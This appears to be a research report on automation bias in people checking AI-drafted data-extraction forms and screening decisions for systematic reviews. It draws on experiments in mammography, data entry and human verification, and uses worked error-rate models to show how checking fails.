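# Automation bias when people check AI-filled extraction forms and screening decisions

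## What it means to check a machine's draft in a systematic review

A systematic review tries to find every study on one question, judge how trustworthy each one is, and combine the results. It is the strictest form of evidence synthesis, a group of methods for selecting and combining the findings of many studies. Doctors and guideline panels rely on these reviews when they decide which treatments work. Until recently, people did nearly all of the reading. Now a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, often proposes which studies to include or fills in a form with a study's details, and a person checks the proposal. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. When that tendency is strong, the person approves the machine's errors along with everything else.

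### From search to synthesis

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, a 2026 survey of AI tools, Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues divide a systematic review into six steps: searching, screening, extracting data, assessing quality, analysing and writing up. Database searches for their own survey returned 11,226 records. After removing duplicates, they had 7,841 titles and abstracts to screen. They took 342 articles to the full-text stage and kept 208, then added 14 from other searches. They cite an estimate that an average systematic review takes about 67 weeks, which helps explain why people want a machine to do the first reading.

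An LLM can draft the search query, a string of terms joined by AND and OR, for a person to edit. The next step is screening, which means deciding which studies to include by reading titles and abstracts, then full texts. Booth, in *Study Selection*, quotes the rule set by Cochrane, the international organisation whose handbook is the working standard for health care reviews. Under that rule, one person may do the first pass through titles and abstracts, but two people working independently must make the final decision from the full text.

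Software is used in screening in two ways. Cochrane's Screen4Me service uses machine learning to remove records that are obviously not randomised trials. Reviewers don't receive those records, so they have no draft to check. Rayyan, a commercial screening platform, advertises a tool that shows the reviewer a recommendation to include or exclude, with reasons. *PARIS* (2026), a proposal for automating the whole sequence, cites a test of 18 LLMs on three reviews in which one reviewer's workload fell by between 33% and 93%, depending heavily on how the team had worded its eligibility criteria.

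In data extraction, someone copies a study's characteristics and results into a structured form. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in the Cochrane handbook chapter *Collecting data*, list what such a form may hold, including how many people entered each group and how many dropped out, the dose and timing of the treatment, the scale the investigators used to measure anxiety and whether a high score is good or bad, and the mean and standard deviation for each group at each time point. They also warn that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors. The person who checks the form is therefore probably the last to compare it with the paper.

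The chapter's text dates from October 2019, when each tool handled between one and seven kinds of data and most highlighted a sentence that might contain the answer. A person then had to read the sentence and write down the value. A pre-filled form removes that work. In Covidence's *AI feature* for extraction, as the company described it in November 2026, an LLM reads the full text and suggests entries such as country, setting, sample size and intervention groups, and a reviewer decides on each one. According to ITEA's *AI Assisted (and Automated) Data Extraction*, a project page from a European software research programme, the review platform DistillerSR released a version in March 2026 that processes forms in the background so that people can "validate in bulk".

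The next step is risk-of-bias assessment, which means judging whether flaws in how investigators ran a study could have distorted its result, for instance because many participants dropped out before the final measurement. This requires judgement more than copying, but software drafts it too. *PARIS* cites a comparison on 30 trials in which LLMs matched the experts' judgement on 84.5% to 89.5% of the separate domains. The last step is synthesis, often a meta-analysis, which pools the extracted numbers statistically, so a wrong number in the form goes straight into the pooled result. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* describes how LLMs omit outcomes and invent numbers during extraction, and calls these faults particularly hazardous because they can enter the pooled result unnoticed.

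### Verifying a draft and doing the work twice

Checking can mean independent dual extraction or verification, which are easily confused. In independent dual extraction, two people extract data from the same study without seeing each other's work, then resolve their differences. In verification, one person compares an existing draft with its source. Li and colleagues make independent dual extraction mandatory for outcome data in Cochrane reviews and highly desirable for study characteristics, though they acknowledge that the evidence behind the rule is indirect.

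Double extraction and verification expose errors differently. Suppose two extractors each get one entry in ten wrong, and their errors are independent. On 18% of entries, one is right and the other wrong, so comparing the forms reveals a disagreement. Both are wrong on only 1%, and the comparison misses those errors only if both extractors wrote the same wrong answer. Real errors are less independent, because a confusing table can mislead both people, but the comparison can still reveal errors that nobody suspected. When someone verifies a machine's draft, only one person reads the paper, and that person has already seen the draft's answer. They catch an error only if they suspect it or routinely check every entry against the paper.

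"Verification" can involve very different amounts of reading. Paperguide's *Systematic Review Data Extraction*, a vendor's help page, describes a demanding version in which the checker goes through the fields one at a time, opens the passage behind each value, reads it in context, and decides whether the value answers the field's question, "not just whether it appears in the paper". Someone who validates forms in bulk may do all of this or may only scroll through them.

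Software can also make dual extraction less independent than it looks. Covidence's *Data extraction and quality assessment* page describes some of the usual safeguards. Each reviewer works with the paper and the form side by side, and comments stay hidden from the other reviewer until the consensus stage. But Covidence makes its suggestions for study characteristics available in both the first and the second extraction, so two reviewers who use them are closer to verifying one draft twice than to reading the paper independently. If both accept the same wrong sample size, their forms agree and the error doesn't come up at the consensus stage.

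A person can also extract the data first and then have the machine look for mistakes. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, favour this use when a rapid review (a faster form that accepts some shortcuts) has only one person for a task. That person has at least read the paper before seeing the machine's answer. The case where the machine's answer comes first is harder, and more tempting for a team short of time.

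### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

In an invented example, a trial randomised 240 people and analysed 212. The form has a field for the number randomised, and the software has entered 212. The checker sees 212 in the results table, takes the software's choice as good reason to think it correct, and moves on without opening the flow diagram, which gives 240. This is automation bias, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can persist despite contradictory information. A checker who had seen the 240 might therefore still have left the entry unchanged.

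Automation complacency is checking a machine less closely because it is usually right. Suppose the software fills in thirty forms correctly, then on the thirty-first enters a standard error in the field for the standard deviation, which makes the trial's measurements look far less scattered than they were. The checker would have spotted this on the first form, but by now only checks that every box contains something plausible and no longer opens the paper. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, and in practice both often leave a wrong entry uncorrected.

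Anchoring happens when a value someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it, and it can affect even a checker who looks at the source. Some results appear only in a graph, so somebody has to read the number off the axis. Suppose the software enters 6.2 where a careful reading would give 7.5. The checker measures the graph, decides that 6.2 is too low, and changes it to 6.6, which is still wrong.

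### Counting what the check does

For any single entry, the draft is either right or wrong, and the person either leaves it or changes it.

| | Person leaves the entry | Person changes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is right** | Correct entry stands | False correction |
| **Draft is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

Four rates follow from these outcomes. The acceptance rate is the share of all the machine's entries, right or wrong, that the person leaves unchanged. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the machine's errors that the person detects. The false-correction rate, *f*, is the share of correct entries that the person changes to wrong ones. The residual error rate is the share of entries still wrong after the check. If *e* is the error rate of the draft, and if the person corrects every caught error properly, then

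residual error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the machine's errors that got past the checker, and the second covers errors that the checker introduced. (The anchored reading of the graph breaks the assumption about proper correction. To allow for such cases one would add a third term, for caught errors that the checker replaces with another wrong value.)

Suppose software fills in 1,000 entries and gets 10% of them wrong. The checker corrects 60% of the errors but introduces errors into 1% of the correct entries. That leaves 40 of the original 100 errors and adds 9 new ones, so the finished form contains 49 errors. A year later, the team has better software, with an error rate of 2%, but the checker has relaxed and catches only 30% of the errors. This time 14 of the original 20 errors remain and the checker adds about 10, for a total of about 24. Comparing the two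 finished forms would show that the process had improved, but not that the improvement came entirely from the software while the checker's catch rate halved.

| Per 1,000 entries | Errors in draft | Caught | Missed | Added by checker | Errors at the end | Entries left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 10%, *c* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 49 | 931 |
| *e* = 2%, *c* = 30%, *f* = 1% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 984 |
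| *e* = 2%, *c* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 978 |
| *e* = 2%, nobody checks | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

With the better software, the relaxed checker in the last row catches 6 errors but adds about 10, leaving the form slightly worse than if no one had checked it. A check removes more errors than it adds only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. At *f* = 1%, a checker must catch more than 9% of the errors to improve a draft with 10% errors, but more than 49% to improve one with 2% errors. This result should be read with caution, because a person who has stopped looking will probably change less of everything, so *f* would fall along with *c*. At *f* = 0.2%, the relaxed checker would leave about 16 errors, slightly fewer than the unchecked 20. Still, the better the draft, the more harm a careless correction does relative to the errors a check can remove.

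These values of *e* are plausible. Gartlehner and colleagues cite a review of published tests in which AI tools got between 4% and 31% of extractions wrong, with a median of 14%. For screening, wrong inclusion decisions ran from 0% to 29%, with a median of 10%. At the median for extraction, the first checker above would leave about 65 errors in 1,000 entries. But *e* depends heavily on how strictly errors are scored. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a 2026 test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies, found that most of the faults were partly correct entries, such as a measure without its range, which a lenient scorer wouldn't count. The formula also covers only entries that exist, so it misses any outcome for which the software never created a row.

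The fall in *c* between the two examples is an assumption, but there is reason to take it seriously. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate AI does not always improve the human–AI team, because an update may make the system behave differently from what users have learned to expect. Measuring *e* alone would not reveal this problem, and researchers have mostly measured *e*. In the 222 articles that Harasgama and colleagues collected, the most common outcomes were technical scores for the tool, and only one article evaluated a tool in a randomised trial.

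Teams may also decide to check only part of the draft. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends this for Quicker, a tool whose numerical extraction reached only about 72% precision, on the ground that a full re-check would cancel the time saved. Unchecked entries keep the draft's error rate. If the first checker above looked at a random tenth of the 1,000 entries, about 95 errors would remain instead of 49. Checking a random tenth is a reasonable way to estimate the draft's error rate. Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, had a second reviewer check that share of the publications from which a single reviewer had extracted data. But a check of this size does very little to correct the form unless the team aims it at the entries that matter most, as the recommendation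 for Quicker does.

The acceptance rate is the easiest of the four rates to obtain. Paperguide keeps both the AI's value and the person's edit, and *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, recommends that teams record which fields the AI filled and which ones people edited. Such a log is useful, but a high acceptance rate is ambiguous. If 2% of a draft is wrong, a perfect checker leaves 98% of the entries unchanged and the relaxed checker leaves 98.4%. Telling them apart requires a reference standard, which is a set of answers that researchers treat as correct, though it may contain errors. Without one, the relaxed checker's log shows 984 untouched entries but not which 14 of them are wrong.

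## Why people accept a wrong suggestion

A checker who has already seen the form reads the paper differently from one who hasn't. In the invented trial that randomised 240 people and analysed 212, if the form gives 212 as the number randomised, a checker may well search the PDF for 212. The search will succeed because the software took the number from the paper, but 212 is the number analysed, not the number randomised. Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 experiments, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describes the same habit in doctors reading chest X-rays, who tended to look for evidence that agreed with the advice.

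### Anchoring on the displayed value

Experimenters can isolate anchoring by varying when the suggestion appears. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti cover, Agudo and colleagues asked people to assess a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues also compared seeing the AI's answer first with judging first, in a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved the doctors' accuracy overall, but it also pulled them further towards the AI's wrong answers. A pre-filled form could work the same way, making the finished review more accurate on average but the machine's errors harder to see. When doctors judged first, some stuck to their first opinion if the AI disagreed, and some trusted the AI too much afterwards if it agreed.

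Cao and colleagues found that people moved closer to a suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it. They resisted it better in a spatial reasoning task, where they could work out the answer. If this also holds for extraction, anchoring should be worst for values that people have to estimate, such as a mean read off a graph, and mildest for numbers printed in a table.

### Attention and a machine that is usually right

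Anchoring can mislead checkers who look at the source, but many don't look, and complacency explains why. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to competition for attention. When someone has manual work to do as well as a machine to watch, the manual work gets the attention. This is a sensible use of limited attention until the machine fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

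Their theory fits a reviewer who checks forms between other jobs, but less obviously one whose only job is checking forms. However, Romeo and Conti cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, and tied it more to mental load than to doing several tasks at once.

Shifting attention to what AI flags can help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists spent more time on the areas that AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. AI support improved their detection of cancer, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The shift is useful when the AI usually flags the right areas, but it can make people more likely to miss what the AI didn't flag.

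### What it costs to find one error

Suppose that checking one entry against the paper takes 2 minutes. If 5% of the entries in a draft are wrong, a full check takes an average of 40 minutes for each error present. If 1% are wrong, it takes 200 minutes. For a checker who catches only 60% of the errors, the time per error caught is about 67 minutes in the first draft and 333 in the second. Each entry takes as much work to check in the better draft, but 99 checks out of 100 end with the checker agreeing with the machine.

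Even a diligent, skeptical person in that position can start skipping entries. Whether they are right to skip depends on how much the errors would affect the review. Three hours is a long time to spend finding a wrongly recorded country, but it is reasonable for finding a wrong primary outcome that would reverse the pooled result.

The 2 minutes is also a misleading average, because confirming the country takes seconds, while confirming a standard deviation that the software calculated from a confidence interval may take ten minutes and a calculator. Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty verification complexity, and they conclude that people are more likely to trust the machine's answer without good reason when it is harder to confirm. Checkers are therefore less likely to verify the calculated entries, which may well be the ones that most need a check.

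Some experimental evidence supports this account. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard, people who verified the recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Romeo and Conti add that stressing the participants' responsibility for the outcome did not significantly change how thoroughly they verified, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people skip checks because they don't care.

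*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which people missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. Neither harder tasks nor interruptions made these failures more common. This doesn't refute the explanation that people accept wrong suggestions because checking takes effort, since a harder task doesn't necessarily make a suggestion harder to check. But it does count against any version of that explanation in which more load always means more bias.

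### Rare errors and the reluctance to object

Errors in a good draft are also easy to miss because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

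One might assume that people who miss rare targets have become worse at recognising them. Signal detection theory offers another possibility. Imagine that every entry in a form arouses some degree of suspicion in the checker. Wrong entries arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong entries look fine and some correct ones look odd. The checker changes an entry when the suspicion passes a threshold. Two quantities then describe the checker. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well suspicion separates wrong entries from right ones, and the criterion measures how much suspicion the checker needs before objecting:

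d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-correction rate)

criterion = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-correction rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. (Psychologists write the criterion as *c*, but this report uses the word to avoid confusion with the catch rate.) A checker with a higher criterion is more reluctant to object.

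A checker who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct entries has a d′ of about 2.6. If the catch rate then halves, several things could have happened:

| Checker | Catch rate | False-correction rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| More reluctant to object | 30% | 0.1% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Skips half the entries at random | 30% | 0.5% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
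| Judges entries less well | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The reluctant checker tells right from wrong exactly as well as before and catches fewer errors only because of the higher threshold. Distinguishing this person from the other two requires the false-correction rate as well as the catch rate, but the false-correction rate is so low that it is hard to measure. In a study with 200 correct entries, a rate of 1% would produce about two false corrections and a rate of 0.1% probably none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

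Reluctance may even be the better policy when the software makes few errors. If 2% of 1,000 entries are wrong, the reluctant checker misses 14 errors and adds about 1, leaving 15 wrong entries, while the readier checker at the top of the table leaves 18. If 10% are wrong, the reluctant checker leaves about 71 and the readier one 49. So a threshold that suits accurate software leaves many avoidable errors if the software gets worse, or is less accurate on a new topic, and the checker doesn't notice.

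For visual search, the evidence mostly suggests that people miss rare targets because they are reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that rarity raises the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target, and leaves d′, their ability to tell targets from non-targets, largely unchanged. The paper also describes a leading theory with a second threshold, for quitting, which sets how long people search before deciding that nothing is there. A checker with a low quitting threshold looks at the entry briefly, sees nothing wrong and accepts it.

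The low-prevalence effect may not apply to people who never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which it appeared only when participants received feedback. Being told many times in a row that they were correct to find nothing apparently teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the effect sometimes disappeared, and in some classification tasks it reversed, so that people began to count borderline cases as targets. People who check extraction forms rarely get feedback, so on this evidence the rarity of errors might do little harm to their checking.

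But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found the effect without giving feedback. Their 60 participants searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether participants had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed rare targets more often, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. This finding relies on self-reports, and the experimenters did not control whose mind wandered. Still, boredom is a plausible hazard for someone checking a ninetieth correct entry in a row, and it should look more like the third row of the table than the second. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to respond more slowly among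 the remedies that failed. Mind wandering would help explain this, because people's minds can also wander during the extra time.

### Two studies of mammogram readers

Some of the best measurements of how wrong suggestions affect experts come from mammography. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 NHS Breast Screening Programme readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the tool missed the cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

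When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They already missed 29% of these cancers without AI, so the AI accounts for only 32 points of the 61% they missed with it. Similarly, a checker who overlooks a wrong sample size in an extraction form might have copied it wrongly unaided, so a catch rate doesn't show how much the AI's draft contributed unless it is compared with unaided work.

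The eye-tracking data are harder to interpret. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers using it made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected lesions to reduced search effort. But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Readers may have skipped the lesions, which an average over the whole image would hide, or they may have looked at the lesions but needed stronger evidence before reporting them.

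When the AI wrongly flagged healthy breasts, readers raised fewer false alarms with its marks than without them. Their specificity, the share of these breasts they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. They may have doubted the marks, or the AI's low suspicion scores may have reassured them, in which case they were following the AI here too. The second explanation fits a case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, in which the AI placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, and only two did so with the AI.

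Across both sets of cases, the readers recalled fewer women in the second, AI-aided round. A higher criterion for recall would produce this drop, but the unaided round always came first, so something other than the AI could have made the readers more cautious about recalling women. The tool was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in a clinic, and the readers had little experience working with AI.

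Most discussions of automation bias cite an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, after seeing a category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually made up the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

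| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column approximates how often readers caught a wrong suggestion, and experience more than doubled that rate. But the drop from left to right overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Inside Precision Medicine makes clear that the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so the drop also includes the benefit of right ones.

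Later work also finds that experience helps, but doesn't establish how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated scans on which the AI had raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. Each percentage is based on 30 readings. However, Taib and colleagues tested experienced readers, who still lost 32 points of sensitivity.

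### From images to documents

There is a lot of wider evidence, but little of it applies directly to systematic reviews. The 35 experiments in Romeo and Conti's review had 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them in a single study of aircraft identification. Eleven of the experiments came from health care, and none asked people to copy data from a paper. Romeo and Conti conclude that trust in the machine and task complexity are the main drivers of automation bias, and that professional experience is the best protection. They searched for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, so their collection is better evidence of what makes the bias stronger than of how common it is.

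Three of the 35 studies found no general tendency to follow AI advice. Their participants accepted advice that matched what they already believed and resisted the rest. Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain why radiologists followed AI advice even though they rated it poorly. Both patterns could occur in a review team. A reviewer who expects a drug to work might accept an inflated effect but recheck the paper when the AI reports a null result. The remaining errors would then tend to favor the drug, which is worse for a pooled estimate than random errors.

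Checking an extraction form differs from reading a mammogram mainly because the paper usually contains the answer. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram for another minute may still not know whether a shadow is cancer. But if the AI entered 212 and the paper's flow diagram shows 240, a checker who opens the diagram knows the entry is wrong. Rereading therefore raises d′, the ability to tell wrong entries from correct ones, so the checker can catch more errors without making more false corrections. Doubting a correct entry also does little harm, since the checker can spend 2 minutes looking it up and then leave it unchanged. For entries that can be looked up, the effort of looking and the willingness to look probably matter more than skill.

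Some entries require more judgment, as reading a mammogram does. The paper may not specify whether the figure after the ± sign is a standard deviation or a standard error, and it rarely states whether a flaw in the trial was serious enough to matter. Anchoring can have more influence on these entries, and experience should help more with them.

The low-prevalence effect is the hardest to apply to form checking. Form fields come one at a time, so the checker doesn't have to search a cluttered image for a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that in some laboratory tasks, part of the effect is a habit of pressing the "absent" key too fast. That habit is unlikely to form when each check takes 2 minutes with the paper open, but it could easily form in someone who approves entries with a click. Screening consists largely of such quick decisions, and wrong exclusions can be far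 rarer there than wrong entries in a form.

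## How well people check extractions made by other people

Reviewers were checking each other's extraction forms long before software filled any in, and they do it less well than one might expect. Their performance is the baseline for judging whether people check an AI's drafts badly.

### How often one person gets it wrong

Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six studies on the subject. In one, by Horton and colleagues, single extractors got roughly a quarter of the entries wrong, either by recording something incorrectly or by leaving something out. In another, by Jones and colleagues, a statistician checked the data in a set of Cochrane reviews and found errors in about half of them. All of the errors changed a pooled result, but none changed a review's conclusions.

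Some of these errors are really disagreements. Carroll and colleagues treated their own review of hip replacement as correct and counted any differences from it as errors in two other reviews of the same eight trials. Error rates ranged from 8% to 42% and were highest for choosing which result to extract, rather than for copying it inaccurately. The pooled relative risks differed by at most 0.05.

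### The first comparison of verification with independent extraction

*Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, 2006) tested two methods on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. For each trial, one pair of reviewers used independent dual extraction and another pair used verification, which the paper calls "single" extraction although a second person checked every form. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the error rates as 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with independent extraction. The verified forms therefore had about 22% more errors, but verification took over a third less time.

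The study had only four participants and covered only one topic. The reference standard came from one reviewer's extraction, which a statistician had verified, so any error the statistician missed counted as a correct answer.

Mathes and colleagues describe the 21.7% gap in this study as a "risk difference" in their text. That would mean about 22 extra errors per 100 entries, but the real figure is about 3. One of them had extracted the data for their review and another had verified it. They use the correct term, "relative difference", in the key to their table, so they may have made the mistake while writing and not while extracting the data. Still, a verifier could easily miss this kind of error, because the number matches the source and only its meaning is wrong.

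### The Data Abstraction Assistant trial

Li (2025), in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction*, describes a larger trial, with 26 pairs of people. Each pair had one member who had published at least three systematic reviews and one who had published fewer. Every pair extracted six articles, two by each of three methods, in random order:

- **Ordinary verification.** The less experienced person filled in the form, and the more experienced one checked it and could change any entry.
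- **Verification with source links.** The pair did the same, but used software called Data Abstraction Assistant to link each entry to its place in the article.
- **Independent dual extraction.** The pair settled their differences by discussion.

According to the protocol, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), the 48 articles came from four reviews, on topics from preventing falls to treating depression with omega-3 fatty acids. The median form had 121 entries. Two investigators prepared an answer key, and a program counted any difference from it, including an omission, as an error.

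Errors remained in 17% of entries after verification with source links, 16% after ordinary verification and 15% after independent extraction. The odds of an error (wrong entries divided by right ones) with source links were 1.08 times those with ordinary verification (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.17) and 1.12 times those with independent extraction (1.03 to 1.22). Only the second interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

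The methods differed much more in time. Verification with source links took 20 minutes longer per article than ordinary verification (interval 1 to 40) but 46 minutes less than independent extraction (26 to 66), so independent extraction took about 66 minutes longer than ordinary verification. One percentage point on a 121-entry form is just over one error. If the one-point gap wasn't chance, the independent pairs spent roughly 55 extra minutes for each error they avoided.

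An early analysis by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, put the three methods' error rates at 18%, 17% and 17%. It suggested that teams reconsider independent extraction, since verification gave similar accuracy in less time. That is reasonable advice for choosing between these methods, but similar error rates don't show whether the methods removed most of the errors or left most of them in.

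### How many errors the verifiers removed

Telling which happened requires the error rate of the drafts before verification. The independent arm offers a rough substitute, because everyone in it first filled in a form alone. E, Saldanha and colleagues, in *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, found errors in 21% of the less experienced members' entries and 19% of their partners'. If the less experienced people drafted about as well in the verification arm, ordinary verification lowered the error rate from 21% to 16%, removing only about a quarter of the errors. In planning the trial, Saldanha and colleagues had assumed that a verifier would correct half of the errors in a draft, lowering the rate from 24% to 12%.

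The verifiers may have caught more than a quarter of the errors, because this is a net figure and they may also have made some correct entries wrong. By the formula from the first section, if they had caught half of the errors and still ended with 16% of entries wrong, they would have had to make 7% of the correct entries wrong, which seems unlikely for people with three published reviews. They may also have noticed some errors but replaced them with other wrong answers, which would not show up in the totals.

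A more serious worry is that some departures from the answer key were probably defensible readings of an unclear article, which a good verifier would leave alone. If 10 entries in every 100 were of this kind, only 11 of the 21 "errors" would be real, and removing 5 of them would mean a catch rate of 45%. The drafts' error rate may also have been above 21%, if people take less care when they know someone will check their work.

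Even 45% isn't high, given that the conditions favoured the checker. The more experienced person checked the less experienced one's work, and about one entry in five was wrong, so the checker had little reason for complacency and errors were too common for the low-prevalence effect. A low catch rate on an AI's draft therefore doesn't by itself show automation bias.

Part of the explanation may be that verifiers don't read much of the paper. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial by hand, and a second reviewer took 8.0 minutes to verify it. In half the time, the second reviewer probably didn't look for every item again.

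### Error rates before and after a cross-check

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured errors before and after a check. Zhu and colleagues had described the same trial in a preprint with the same title. The trial randomised 100 postgraduate students in China to start with either 10 trials of a drug or 10 trials of a non-drug treatment, then had them switch. For each trial, the students filled in four cells with the number of people in each of two groups and the number in each group who had a particular side effect. Afterwards, 43 pairs compared their forms, discussed the disagreements and recorded an agreed version.

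| | Wrong before the cross-check | Wrong after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials with at least one wrong cell | 64.65% | 44.88% | 31% |
| Non-drug trials with at least one wrong cell | 59.90% | 39.54% | 34% |
| Single cells, drug trials | 36.31% | 24.07% | 34% |
| Single cells, non-drug trials | 34.14% | 20.81% | 39% |

The pairs removed about a third of the errors, but more than one cell in five was still wrong. The starting error rates are surprisingly high for a task of four numbers per trial, especially as the researchers accepted numbers for either everyone randomised or only those who completed treatment. But the participants were students, most of whom were not reading in their first language, so these rates may not apply to an experienced team. The "before" figures also include students who had no partner for the cross-check.

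Tang and colleagues call the procedure double extraction. Every student who checked another's form had already extracted the same trials, so the results can't show whether independent extraction worked better than verification alone would have. But they show that comparing two independent forms can leave most errors uncorrected.

The preprint also separates numerical errors from mismatches, in which the numbers are attached to the wrong groups. The share of trials with numerical errors fell from 52.12% to 29.54%, while the share with mismatches went from 10.15% to 12.67%, a rise that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on whether a number was right and ignored which group it belonged to. Alternatively, because each trial appears in only one category, some trials with both faults may have moved from numerical errors to mismatches once a pair had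 corrected the number.

### Checking by eye and typing twice

Extraction involves finding the right number in a paper and entering it in a form. Studies of data entry mostly measure only the second step, because participants work from a sheet that already has the answer on it.

*Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 93 papers. On average, 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person typed the data once, and 0.14% were wrong with double entry, where the data are typed twice and any mismatches resolved. When people had to find the values in patients' medical records, which is closer to extraction, the error rate was 6.57%. These averages come from different studies, so the difference between single and double entry may partly reflect different material.

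In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to type 30 data sheets once, to type them once and check them by eye, or to type them twice. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a questionnaire go together, and some of these values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

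A follow-up experiment, *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), added a third technique, reading the data aloud. Both double entry and reading aloud removed significantly more errors than checking by eye, which left 14 times as many in the data. Because reading aloud doesn't produce a second set of data to compare with the first, its success suggests that some of the benefit of double entry comes from making people attend to every item, which a verifier could also do.

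### What independence buys

Comparing two independent versions reveals errors that nobody suspected, which explains why double entry catches slips, such as 73 typed for 37, so much better than checking by eye. Working independently helped much less with extraction. In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, the two members of a pair got 21% and 19% of entries wrong. If those errors had been independent, both people would have been wrong on about 4% of entries and exactly one of them on about 32%, so a pair that settled every disagreement correctly would have finished with about 4% errors, compared with the actual 15%.

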